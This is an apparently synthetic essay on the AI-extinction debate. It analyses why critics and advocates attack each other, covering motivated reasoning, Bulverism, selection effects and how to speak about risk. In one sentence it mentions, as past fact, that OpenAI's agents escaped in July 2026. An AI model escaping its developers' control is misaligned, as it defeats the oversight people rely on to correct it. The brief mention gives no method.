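By then Alexander and Pinker had written a great deal about a rather small disagreement over policy. Hollis Robbins judged the dispute in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), and found that both think AI is dangerous, want regulation and oppose a ban. Robbins gave Pinker a point for calling Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points". Both writers do accept that AI is dangerous, but they may agree less on policy than Robbins suggests, because Alexander supports a global pause.

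Neither letter suggests that dread drove the dispute. Pinker had held the same view for eight years, and wrote a 52-minute article examining a prospect that a person in denial might prefer to avoid. Alexander, who wrote the more hostile letter, believed in the danger. Both men stated ordinary grievances. Alexander objected that Pinker had insulted people who deserved a serious answer, and Pinker objected that Alexander had taken criticism of an idea personally.

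### Earlier attacks

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which described "existential risk" as one of several names for a campaign to demoralize society. He wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that deaths a delayed AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". The manifesto says that its enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people, but calling a policy murder also implies something about the people who support it. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, but if he believes the manifesto's claim that AI will save millions of lives, anger at people who want to delay it follows directly from that belief.

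Other early critics thought AI was already doing too much harm. In *AI Risks* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders divided the debate into doomsayers, who fear extinction; reformers, who fight present harms such as racist policing systems; and warriors, who talk about national security. They sided mostly with the reformers and worried that talk of the apocalypse would distract people from more immediate problems, though later experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that it doesn't.

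Schneier and Sanders granted that the doomsayers "mean the words they use", but also mentioned the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried and Elon Musk's reported views on who should have children, neither of which bears on whether AI is dangerous. A comment below the essay said the passage about Musk looked like an attempt to discredit the concern by association.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the most systematic criticism of this kind in 2024. They named a bundle of seven overlapping ideologies TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. As Wallens summarizes their argument, most of these movements hope to improve or transcend humanity through technology, and effective altruism and longtermism provide a moral reason to put the far future first. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle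 to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They conclude that people who talk about saving humanity from AI often share a vision of the future with the people building it.

This kind of history can explain why a group finds certain ideas attractive, and it gives outsiders a reason to scrutinize the group's aims. It can't show that a warning is false, because people with objectionable beliefs can be right about AI. It also fits some people better than others. Many who fear AI have never heard of Extropianism, and an advocate who wants to stop superintelligence has a conflicting goal with someone who hopes to merge with it.

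Gebru and Torres are awkward examples for the fear explanation. Gebru lost a job at Google after pointing out the risks of ever-larger language models, as Schneier and Sanders recount, and so was warning about AI long before Coxon. Torres is one of the movement's harshest critics but is not especially sceptical that AI could be an existential danger, and objects that the movement's utopian dreams make the danger worse. Someone who accepts the danger and still attacks the people who warn of it can't be doing so to keep believing that AI is safe.

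### What the rival explanations predict

If people attack advocates out of dread, we would expect different attackers than if they do it for money or politics. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Who should attack advocates | When attacks should increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dread of extinction | Anyone who finds the warning frightening | When the warning becomes harder to dismiss |
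| Distrust of AI companies | People who also attack the companies | When executives repeat the warning |
| Money or career | People who would lose from limits on AI | When limits become likely |
| Political allegiance | Supporters of leaders who reject the warning | When those leaders take a side |
| Competition with present harms | People who work on those harms | When extinction gets more attention |
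| Honest judgement that the warning is false and harmful | People who have a counter-argument | When more people believe the warning |

In September 2026 everything in the last column happened within about two weeks. Coxon's colleagues made the warning harder to dismiss, executives repeated it, lawmakers called for regulation, the president took a side, and the news was full of talk about extinction. The sudden increase that Johnston found is compatible with all six explanations. Attacks from earlier in the summer would be more useful for telling them apart, because OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents in late July, which was frightening in itself, but the biggest push for regulation came after Coxon resigned. If attacks on advocates jumped in July, dread would be a more likely explanation, whereas if they increased only after politicians got involved, money and politics would be more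 likely.

Distrust of AI companies is most plausible as an explanation for attacks by writers such as Tenbarge, Ball and Wallens, who criticize the companies at least as harshly as they criticize the people who warn of AI catastrophe. Their view of AI is not very comforting either. Tenbarge thinks that AI is polluting towns, spreading disinformation and producing fake nude images while billionaires profit from everyone's panic. Someone who wanted to feel better about AI could find a more comforting belief, though this one is still less frightening than extinction.

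Financial interest fits the groups in Johnston's analysis, but it is a poor general explanation. Amodei and Hubinger endorsed the warning, although they had far more to lose from strict limits on AI than Ball or Tenbarge did. A defender of the financial explanation could say that the warning is good for Anthropic's business, but then a financial stake would predict both support and hostility, so the explanation would predict little.

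Political allegiance seems to affect what the attacks say more than whether they happen. Some of the accounts that Johnston studied accuse advocates of promoting a left-wing or globalist agenda, while Wallens accuses them of hiding a reactionary one. These accusations can't both be right, and each side appears to have identified advocates with its existing political opponents, as one would expect if its politics came before its views on AI.

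Competition with present harms explains some of the 2023 critics and part of what Tenbarge wrote, but not Trump or Andreessen. Honest judgement explains the most cases. Hamiel, Lambert, Korman and Pinker all give reasons for thinking that the forecast is wrong, and Hamiel claims not to have wanted to write about Coxon, and to have done so because the story kept circulating. People can be contemptuous because they sincerely find an idea contemptible, though that doesn't make their insults fair.

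Dread is the least supported explanation, though the evidence against it is limited. None of the named attackers reports having been frightened, but people who had talked themselves out of a fear wouldn't report it. The explanation requires fear, then disbelief, then hostility, and the better evidence against it is that the following cases don't show that sequence. Hubinger accepts a horrifying forecast calmly enough to put a number on it, and supports the messenger. Lambert rejects the forecast but defends the messenger. Tenbarge's frightened readers looked for information, and Torres attacks the movement without denying the danger.

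Advocates can be hostile too, which is a further problem for anyone who explains attacks by disbelief in AI risk. Alexander's letter is one example, and advocates also fight among themselves. In October and November 2026, they argued about whether safety-minded people should refuse to build advanced AI and tell everyone why, a strategy Alexander opposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, called many of Alexander's arguments "quite poor" by Alexander's own standards. Mowshowitz also argued that building something that might kill everyone is "deontologically evil", meaning wrong whatever good might come of it. That standard implies that thousands of engineers are doing evil in their jobs. Someone who believes these engineers are endangering everyone alive has a reason to use such harsh language, just as Andreessen has a reason to be angry at people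 who might delay a cure.

### Who bothers to write criticism

Public attacks are also a poor sample of what disbelievers think. A blogger who doubts AI risk and has written many criticisms of it illustrates this with a story about a man who has never thought about God. Two polite, well-prepared Christians knock on his door. He waits for atheists to come and make their case, but none do. Online, he finds mostly crude jokes and people complaining about their parents, and he concludes that the Christians are probably right.

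He overlooks who has a reason to make an effort. Believers think souls are at stake, so they print brochures and train speakers. Most atheists have little reason to campaign against religion, and those who do tend to be angry with it, amused by it or unusually fond of arguing. Similarly, people who think AI might kill everyone have a strong reason to spend years explaining why, while people who find the idea unconvincing usually move on. The critics who remain have some other motive, such as moral outrage, politics, money, dislike of particular advocates, or enjoyment of taking apart a strange idea.

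Made-up numbers can show how large this effect could be. Suppose 6,000 people reject a warning and 300 of them are angry about it. If 30% of the angry people and 1% of the other 5,700 write one post each, the angry people produce 90 posts and the rest produce 57. About 61% of the criticism would then come from angry people, although only 5% of those who rejected the warning were angry. An advocate who read all 147 posts would greatly overestimate how many disbelievers are angry.

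When the blogger wrote, AI companies had little reason to pay for attacks on advocates, because no law threatened their profits. The blogger predicted that this funding would come if regulation became a serious prospect, and Johnston's account of industry-backed political groups suggests that it has.

Readers of the blogger's essay raised two good objections. The first was that a nasty remark may take very little motivation, because people love to criticize, especially when someone seems to threaten their sense of moral superiority. That would fit Minson and Monin's findings about vegetarians. The second was that money or outrage would not turn a person who posts insults into a careful scholar, because good work on either side comes mostly from people who already care about the truth. Strong motivation might be necessary for a long, serious critique but not sufficient.

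Because of the selection effect, nobody can estimate how common fear is among disbelievers by reading what the angriest of them post. The effect doesn't count against fear in particular, because fear is a strong motive. If a few disbelievers are secretly terrified, they too might write far more than their share.

A researcher could do better by drawing a random sample of the replies to Coxon's posts, separating criticism from hostility, and reading what the same accounts had posted over the previous year. Accounts that had called AI companies liars before September would be evidence for the distrust explanation, and accounts that repeat the attacks of a party or an employer would be evidence for the political and financial explanations. The accounts most relevant to the fear explanation would be those that had posted anxiously about AI in July, after the Hugging Face hack, and were calling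 Coxon a lunatic by the middle of September.

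## What a charge of motivated reasoning proves, and what it does to debate

People who doubt that AI will kill everyone often attribute their opponents' beliefs to motives, and their opponents do the same to them. If such a charge is true, it is a reason to give someone's opinion less weight, but it doesn't show that the opinion is wrong. Experiments on disagreement suggest that people become less willing to reason with opponents they consider biased.

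### Motives for sounding the alarm

In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng asks why people who know a lot about AI warn of human extinction, a fear he thinks owes more to science fiction than to science. His answer is largely about incentives. Like Sacks and Tenbarge, he thinks the warnings help companies attract investors and influence regulation. In his account, this influence comes at the expense of competitors who give their models away. He adds that legislators can pose as saviours, and that anyone who sells help with AI regulations benefits from having more of them.

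Ng also describes a slower process that needs no calculation. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receives attention and praise, and says something more alarming next time. After a few rounds, the person feels obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said.

These incentives are real, but Ng gives little evidence of how many people they have influenced. The pressure to be consistent also applies to sceptics such as Pinker, who has defended much the same view of AI since 2018. Ng largely withdraws his point about incentives at the end, where he says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he usually sticks to the merits of a policy. He then states his own loyalties to the AI community and open-source software, as more people on both sides could do.

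Another sceptic, writing for readers who mostly worry about AI, assumed that the alarmed experts were sincere and considered two possible psychological causes of their alarm. One was a general sense of foreboding. Tali Sharot, whose work on bad news is much disputed, has noted that people tend to be optimistic about their own lives and gloomy about their country's future. The other was motivated reasoning, since intelligent people are good at building an argument around an emotion. When a reader objected, the writer conceded that psychoanalysing people from a distance isn't much use, but defended a narrower claim. If experts generally overestimate the dangers of their own field, we can lower their forecasts, just as we add a few months to a builder's estimate.

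That is a legitimate use of research on bias, because it requires no guess about any one person's feelings. People know how much to add to a builder's estimate because they have seen many buildings finished late, but nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of human extinction.

Other critics do guess at feelings. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, attributes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's views partly to "a very human obsession with death". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) attributes AI insiders' warnings to self-importance and the pursuit of investment. Watkins's explanation reverses PauseAI's, since a preoccupation with death now leads people to believe the warning instead of rejecting it. Both explanations could be true of different people, but an emotion that can produce either belief does little to explain why a given person holds one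 of them.

The journalist Sigal Samuel offers an explanation that doesn't rely on hidden motives. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly kill us all. Yudkowsky puts the odds at 99.5% and Soares at more than 95%. Others see AI as a normal technology, like electricity, that society will adapt to. Samuel found each case compelling while reading it but could not hold both in mind at once, as with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck.

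The headline, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, is harsher than Samuel's own view, which is that both camps have a worldview in which assumptions, values and ways of interpreting evidence support one another. Two honest people could therefore read the same evidence and reach very different conclusions. Samuel also reports that Yudkowsky started out wanting to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, and still considers it desirable in principle because it could help humanity settle other solar systems. He is therefore unlikely to have started out wanting to believe in doom, though after two decades of warning about it, he has a reputation at stake.

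### Bias in both camps

A neuroscientist who used to study motivated reasoning and now works on AI safety has made the charge against everyone who argues about AI. Experts develop reliable intuitions in fields such as chess and firefighting, where they practice often and quickly learn whether they were right. People who forecast the effects of superintelligence never get that feedback, so their wishes can influence their judgment more.

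In a typical experiment, bias has a modest effect, with people rating evidence about 8% to 16% more highly when they like its conclusion. But people also tend to read more of what they agree with. One analysis of many experiments found that they had nearly twice the odds of choosing an article they agreed with over one they disagreed with. They may also remember what they agree with slightly better. Then they consult experts they respect, who have been through the same process.

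The neuroscientist tried to estimate how these effects build on each other. If the evidence, fairly weighed, justified 50% confidence in a claim, then by this estimate a very careful person inclined to believe it would end up about 58% confident, and a typical participant in these experiments about 87%.

These numbers are mostly guesswork, as the neuroscientist stresses. The calculation treats reading twice as much on one side as receiving evidence twice as strong, which would be right only if readers made no allowance for their own choice of reading. It also assumes that most of the biases push in the same direction. Even so, it is plausible that small biases can add up to a large one, and this would apply to advocates and critics alike.

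The way a question is framed, one of the suspected biases, can greatly change forecasts about AI. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen for AI to cause a disaster, and estimated the risk at about 5%, later raised to 10%. Soares instead listed things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive, and put the risk above 90%. Suppose that each list has six independent items, each with a 60% chance of happening. The chance that all six happen is 0.6 to the sixth power, or about 5%. That is the chance of disaster on the first list but the chance of survival on the second, which makes the chance of disaster there about 95%.

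Neither framing is dishonest, and someone who thought hard about both lists would not give every item 60%. But a person who uses only one list could reach an extreme answer through moderate judgements, none of which would look biased.

The neuroscientist thinks both camps are biased, but that the bias is stronger on one side. Advocates have emotional reasons to believe in doom, such as loyalty to their group and a wish to be proved right, and some members of the public dislike change. But many advocates also love technology and think a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and perhaps spare their families from death. They argue against building it now, even though they would be delighted to find a good argument for doing so.

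This argument resembles the rule that a confession deserves more weight than a boast, and it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks advocates enjoy the prospect of disaster. But it doesn't establish that the temptation towards optimism is stronger overall. Someone who has warned of catastrophe for ten years, and whose friends and employer share the belief, would lose a great deal by giving it up. The experiments by Engelmann and colleagues also count slightly against the argument, because people deceived themselves to escape a loss but not to enjoy the prospect of a gain. Even if optimism were the stronger temptation for most people, that would not show how dangerous AI is.

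The neuroscientist's readers raised some useful objections. One pointed out that a person who has already examined a hundred bad arguments for a view may reasonably spend little time on the next one, though an experimenter would record this as bias. Another thought people are too quick to deny that anyone can be confident, because someone who really understands the arguments on every side may be right to disagree with other experts, even if most people who believe they are in that position are mistaken. A third said that when experts' estimates of doom run from 1% to 99%, we should conclude that nobody knows, and that even the low figures are too high for a risk of this kind.

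### Explaining a belief and refuting it

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence for a chemical structure, but chemists tested the idea and it was right.

In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis named a common version of this mistake "Bulverism", after an imaginary boy called Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver hears his father explain a fact about triangles, and his mother reply that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he doesn't need to refute an opponent, and can just assume that the opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis argued that one has to show that a person is wrong before explaining how they came to be wrong.

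Lewis also gave the example of someone who claims to have a large bank balance. Examining this person's psychology would never reveal whether the claim was wishful thinking. The only way to find out is to check the accounts. If the sums are right, the wish doesn't matter, and if they are wrong, it may be interesting to ask whether the wish caused the error.

Both sides of the AI debate try to explain their opponents' beliefs without first checking whether those beliefs are true. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot compares AI warnings with older prophecies of the apocalypse and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". But people can have ancient anxieties about a real danger. Similarly, a critic of AI risk may be terrified of death and still be right that the danger is small.

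Fear can even make a critic more careful. In a 2002 study by Erica Dawson and colleagues, participants chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people fail this puzzle because they look only for cards that could confirm the rule. About half of the participants whose rule implied that they might die early tested it properly, compared with about 15% of the others. A critic horrified by the thought of extinction might likewise find a real mistake that calmer readers missed.

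Showing that someone's reasoning is motivated is also harder than it seems. The political scientist Andrew Little proved in 2025 that outsiders often can't tell motivated reasoning from honest disagreement. If they don't know what people believed beforehand, and have only a rough guide to their motives, such as party membership, they can't rule out that the opinions came from unbiased people who started with different beliefs.

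Suppose two people see evidence that is four times as likely to appear if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. The first initially thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, and would move to 50% if they weighed the evidence correctly. But because they want to feel safe, they treat the evidence as only twice as likely if AI is dangerous, and stop at 33%. The second starts at 11%, weighs the evidence correctly, and also ends up at 33%. A survey taken afterwards would record the same answer from both. This is a precise version of the objection that critics made to psychologists in the 1970s.

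An advocate who interprets every objection as denial also can't count any of those objections as evidence for the explanation from fear. Karl Popper complained of the same defect in the theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler, which could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who sacrifices his life to save the child. Since no behaviour would have surprised the theorists, none of it could count as evidence for their theories.

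To avoid this, advocates should be able to describe someone who rejects the warning without being in denial. The sceptical forecasters in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues seem to fit this description, because they studied the arguments for weeks and could summarize the other side's case. An advocate who thinks even those forecasters are in denial should say what a person would have to do to be considered a sceptic who is not in denial.

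### What a biased opinion is worth

Nobody can check claims about superintelligence the way Lewis recommends checking accounts, because much of the relevant evidence doesn't exist yet. Most people have to rely partly on what others think, so it matters whether those people are biased. Some made-up numbers can illustrate how much that bias matters.

If 200 of 1,000 similar warnings are right, a listener should give each one a 20% chance of being right before hearing anyone's reaction. If people are equally likely to insult the messenger whether or not the warning is right, an insult is not evidence either way, and the chance stays at 20%.

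A careful sceptic does better than that. Suppose this sceptic dismisses 30% of the 200 true warnings and 90% of the 800 false ones. That is 60 true warnings and 720 false ones, so about 8% of the dismissed warnings are true. Now suppose that dread makes another sceptic dismiss 80% of the true warnings and 95% of the false ones. This sceptic dismisses 160 true warnings and 760 false ones, so about 17% of the dismissed warnings are true.

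| | Chance the warning is right after a dismissal | Chance the warning is right after an endorsement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful sceptic | 8% | 64% |
| Sceptic driven by dread | 17% | 50% |

So dread makes a sceptic's dismissal much less informative, but the dismissal still slightly lowers the chance that the warning is right. Bias weakens testimony without turning it into evidence for the opposite. An advocate who says "they only deny it because they're scared" can, at best, raise the listener's estimate that the warning is right from 8% back to 17%. If the listener thinks there is only an even chance that the accusation is true, the estimate rises to about 13%.

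The right-hand column is also useful. Sceptics driven by dread seldom endorse a warning, but when one does, the endorsement deserves attention. Bengio, who admitted that he had avoided the subject for personal reasons before speaking out, overcame a motive to disbelieve.

Several biased opinions can together count as much as one careful opinion, but only if people reached them independently. About six independent sceptics motivated by dread would be needed to lower the chance to 8%, as one careful sceptic does. If they share the same fear or copy one another, their dismissals add much less evidence. The same is true of a long list of worried experts who all learned the argument from the same few writers.

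The same reasoning applies to Ng's charge. Suppose careful experts raise the alarm about 90% of real dangers and 30% of imaginary ones. A listener who thought a danger had a 20% chance of being real should increase that estimate to about 43% after hearing their alarm. If attention and money led the experts to raise the alarm about 95% of real dangers and 80% of imaginary ones, the estimate should increase only to about 23%, but the listener would still have no reason to go below 20%.

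Hostility would be evidence that a warning is right if true warnings provoked more of it than false ones. If 20% of warnings were true, and insults followed 50% of true warnings and 40% of false ones, an insult would raise the chance that a warning is true from 20% to about 24%. True warnings may attract more insults because they often come with better evidence and so may be more frightening. But false warnings may attract more because they look sillier. If the 50% and 40% were reversed, an insult would lower the chance to about 17%. An advocate who takes abuse as a sign of being right needs some reason to believe that true warnings attract more abuse than false ones.

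The calculation applies only to people's verdicts. When a critic gives an argument, listeners can examine it directly, so they need to know less about the critic. Pinker's point that even a superintelligence would have to learn about the world by experiment is equally good or bad whoever makes it.

### How seeing bias makes a dispute worse

*Bias in bias recognition* reports studies in which participants thought that existing beliefs influenced other people's thoughts and behaviour more than their own. This was true regardless of their age, gender, ethnicity and education. The psychologists Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin examined how such judgements affect a disagreement, in experiments published in 2008 and described in Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*.

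In the first experiments, participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. The researchers also varied how extreme her position was, but this made no significant difference. Participants seem to have judged her bias by how far her opinion was from their own.

Next, participants imagined dealing with a US senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. A psychological profile described the senator as either fairly objective or prone to bias. Nearly everyone preferred cooperative tactics, such as listening closely to the senator's points. But those who had read that the senator was prone to bias were more willing than the others to use competitive tactics, such as attacking the senator's credibility.

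Finally, Kennedy and Pronin found that participants thought an opponent who used competitive tactics was more biased than one who cooperated. Faced with the competitive opponent, they were also less hopeful of a peaceful resolution and more inclined to respond aggressively. Taking their results together, Kennedy and Pronin described a spiral in which disagreement leads people to see bias, which leads them to attack, which makes them look biased to their opponents.

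Each step has some experimental support, but the spiral as a whole is an inference from separate experiments. Participants mostly said how they would treat a hypothetical opponent, and they might have been either more polite or less polite to a real one.

An earlier paper, *Bombing versus negotiating* (2006), suggests why people stop cooperating. In two experiments, participants read that terrorists were either rational and objective or irrational and biased. Those who read the second description were more likely to favour military action and less likely to favour diplomacy. The difference came from whether they thought terrorists could reason, rather than from how they felt about them. They apparently favoured diplomacy less because they thought it wouldn't work.

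A group like PauseAI runs this risk when it tells its supporters that critics are driven by fear. That explanation sounds sympathetic, but it implies that arguing with the critics is useless. A sceptic who calls advocates a doomsday cult implies the same about the advocates.

Seeing opponents as biased might also make people less hostile to them. The neuroscientist reports liking people more after coming to see them as biased and fallible, because the alternative had been to see them as stupid or malicious. Ng also finds it easier to empathize with people when he understands their motives. Kennedy and Pronin compared a biased opponent with an objective one, not with a dishonest one, so their results don't rule this out. Telling people that a critic is frightened might make them more hostile if they had thought the critic was reasonable, but less hostile if they had thought the critic was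 lying for money.

The diagnosis may often be wrong. In four preregistered studies with 1,707 people, participants who disagreed with someone about an issue central to their identity overestimated how threatened the other person felt. The studies concerned threats to people's view of themselves, not fear of death, but an advocate who thinks a critic is panicking could easily be making the same mistake, as could a critic who thinks advocates are hysterical.

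The AI debate would probably be bitter even if nobody accused anyone of bias. Minson and Dorison propose that disagreement turns into conflict when people think the outcome is important, their fates depend on one another, and the evidence is heavily on their side. Few outcomes matter more than human extinction, nobody could opt out of it, and many people on both sides think the evidence is overwhelming. On this account, people could be hostile without any dread, and advocates should be as prone to hostility as their critics.

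Feeling threatened may make people view their opponents more negatively. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, surveyed American Republicans and Democrats. Those who felt more threatened rated the other party more negatively than less threatened respondents did, but rated their own party about the same. The study can't show that the threat caused the dislike. If it did, each side in the AI debate might well dislike the other because it feels threatened by it. Those who warn of AI catastrophe think their opponents could get everyone killed, while Andreessen thinks people who delay AI will cause deaths.

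### Who keeps quiet

Labels such as "doomer" and "AI risk denier" could also harm the debate by silencing people. A researcher who privately thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe might say nothing for fear of sounding like a crank. If many researchers stay quiet, the public will underestimate how worried they are. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for protection from retaliation when they raise safety concerns. Six signed anonymously, evidently because they were afraid to use their names. But the letter was about employers and confidentiality agreements, so it is better evidence that they feared for their careers than that they feared ridicule. On the other hand, Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while still working at Anthropic. Saying so may carry little risk at a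 company where many colleagues share the worry.

Where worry about AI is normal, the pressure may go the other way, and people may fear seeming complacent. When the sceptic who blamed foreboding posted that essay, one reader disagreed with much of it but hoped the writer would stay, and said the forum should welcome sceptical posts about AI. People don't usually need to say this where sceptics already feel welcome. This is only weak evidence of such pressure, since other sceptics may have stayed away because they were bored.

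The wish to avoid a fight can silence people too. The neuroscientist put off writing about motivated reasoning for fear of doing it badly and turning readers against the subject. In a related discussion, the neuroscientist agreed that accusing one side of motivated reasoning could polarize the debate, but worried that if people believed the accusation and never voiced it, everyone would have a distorted picture of the debate.

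Researchers could measure both kinds of silence by surveying AI researchers about the probability of a catastrophe, after telling a random half that their answers would be published with their names and the rest that they would be anonymous. The named answers should be lower than the anonymous ones if people fear ridicule, and higher if they fear seeming complacent. An ordinary computer science department might show the first pattern and an AI safety organization the second.

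### Competing advice on how to speak

Soares thinks that advocates are too timid. He told Samuel that he objects even to the word "risk", because people in a car heading for a cliff shout at the driver to stop rather than discuss "gravity risk". In a 2025 essay on courage, he argued that listeners will treat the idea that AI could kill everyone as shameful if advocates seem ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if advocates present it as an obvious and serious concern.

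The neuroscientist recommends courtesy instead. Annoyed people look for reasons to reject an argument and may keep arguing with the speaker in their heads for days. Advocates should therefore make it easy for others to change their minds, and give a range such as 10% to 30% rather than a single number. They should also mention their own side's motives whenever they bring up the other side's.

One commenter replied that politeness can make a dangerous idea look respectable, and that in a public debate the audience matters more than the opponent. The neuroscientist answered that people should be polite to the person and frank about the argument. Another commenter described arguing about religion with a friend for months, after which they swapped sides for a week. Two weeks later the friend said he had become an agnostic. But the commenter was on the winning side, and people who tried the same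 thing without success would have had less reason to mention it.

The evidence for courtesy is better, though all of it is indirect. In Kennedy and Pronin's experiments, an opponent's aggressive tactics made people more aggressive in return. *Intellectual Humility is Reliably Associated with Constructive Responses to Conflict* reports that people who are more aware that they could be wrong tend to handle both personal and ideological conflicts better. That is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a speaker who sounds humbler would get a better reception. The research on messengers and moral criticism suggests that stating one's good intentions may also help.

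Soares supports his advice mainly with his own experience talking to people about AI. The enormous audience for Coxon's blunt posts doesn't show that they persuaded anyone. Research on fear appeals does support Soares somewhat, though indirectly, since frightening messages tend to persuade slightly more than mild ones. Plain factual corrections also seldom make people hold a mistaken belief more strongly. Psychologists once thought this backfire effect was common, but later experiments mostly failed to find it. Advocates therefore have little reason to be vague about the danger for fear of making things worse.

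Advocates could usually follow both pieces of advice. An engineer who thinks there is a 15% chance of catastrophe can say so without embarrassment, give reasons, and be pleasant to people who disagree. The two pieces of advice conflict when an advocate is very confident of catastrophe. Soares can't give a humble range without misrepresenting what he believes, but the neuroscientist considers very high estimates of doom as implausible as very low ones.

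Neither kind of advice requires telling critics that they are in denial. An experiment could test whether saying so helps. Sceptics would all read the same polite, confident warning about AI, and half of them would also read a paragraph saying that people reject such warnings out of fear. The researchers would then ask how honest the author seemed and offer everyone a longer article on the subject. If Kennedy and Pronin are right, sceptics who read the extra paragraph should think worse of the author, and fewer of them should want the longer article.
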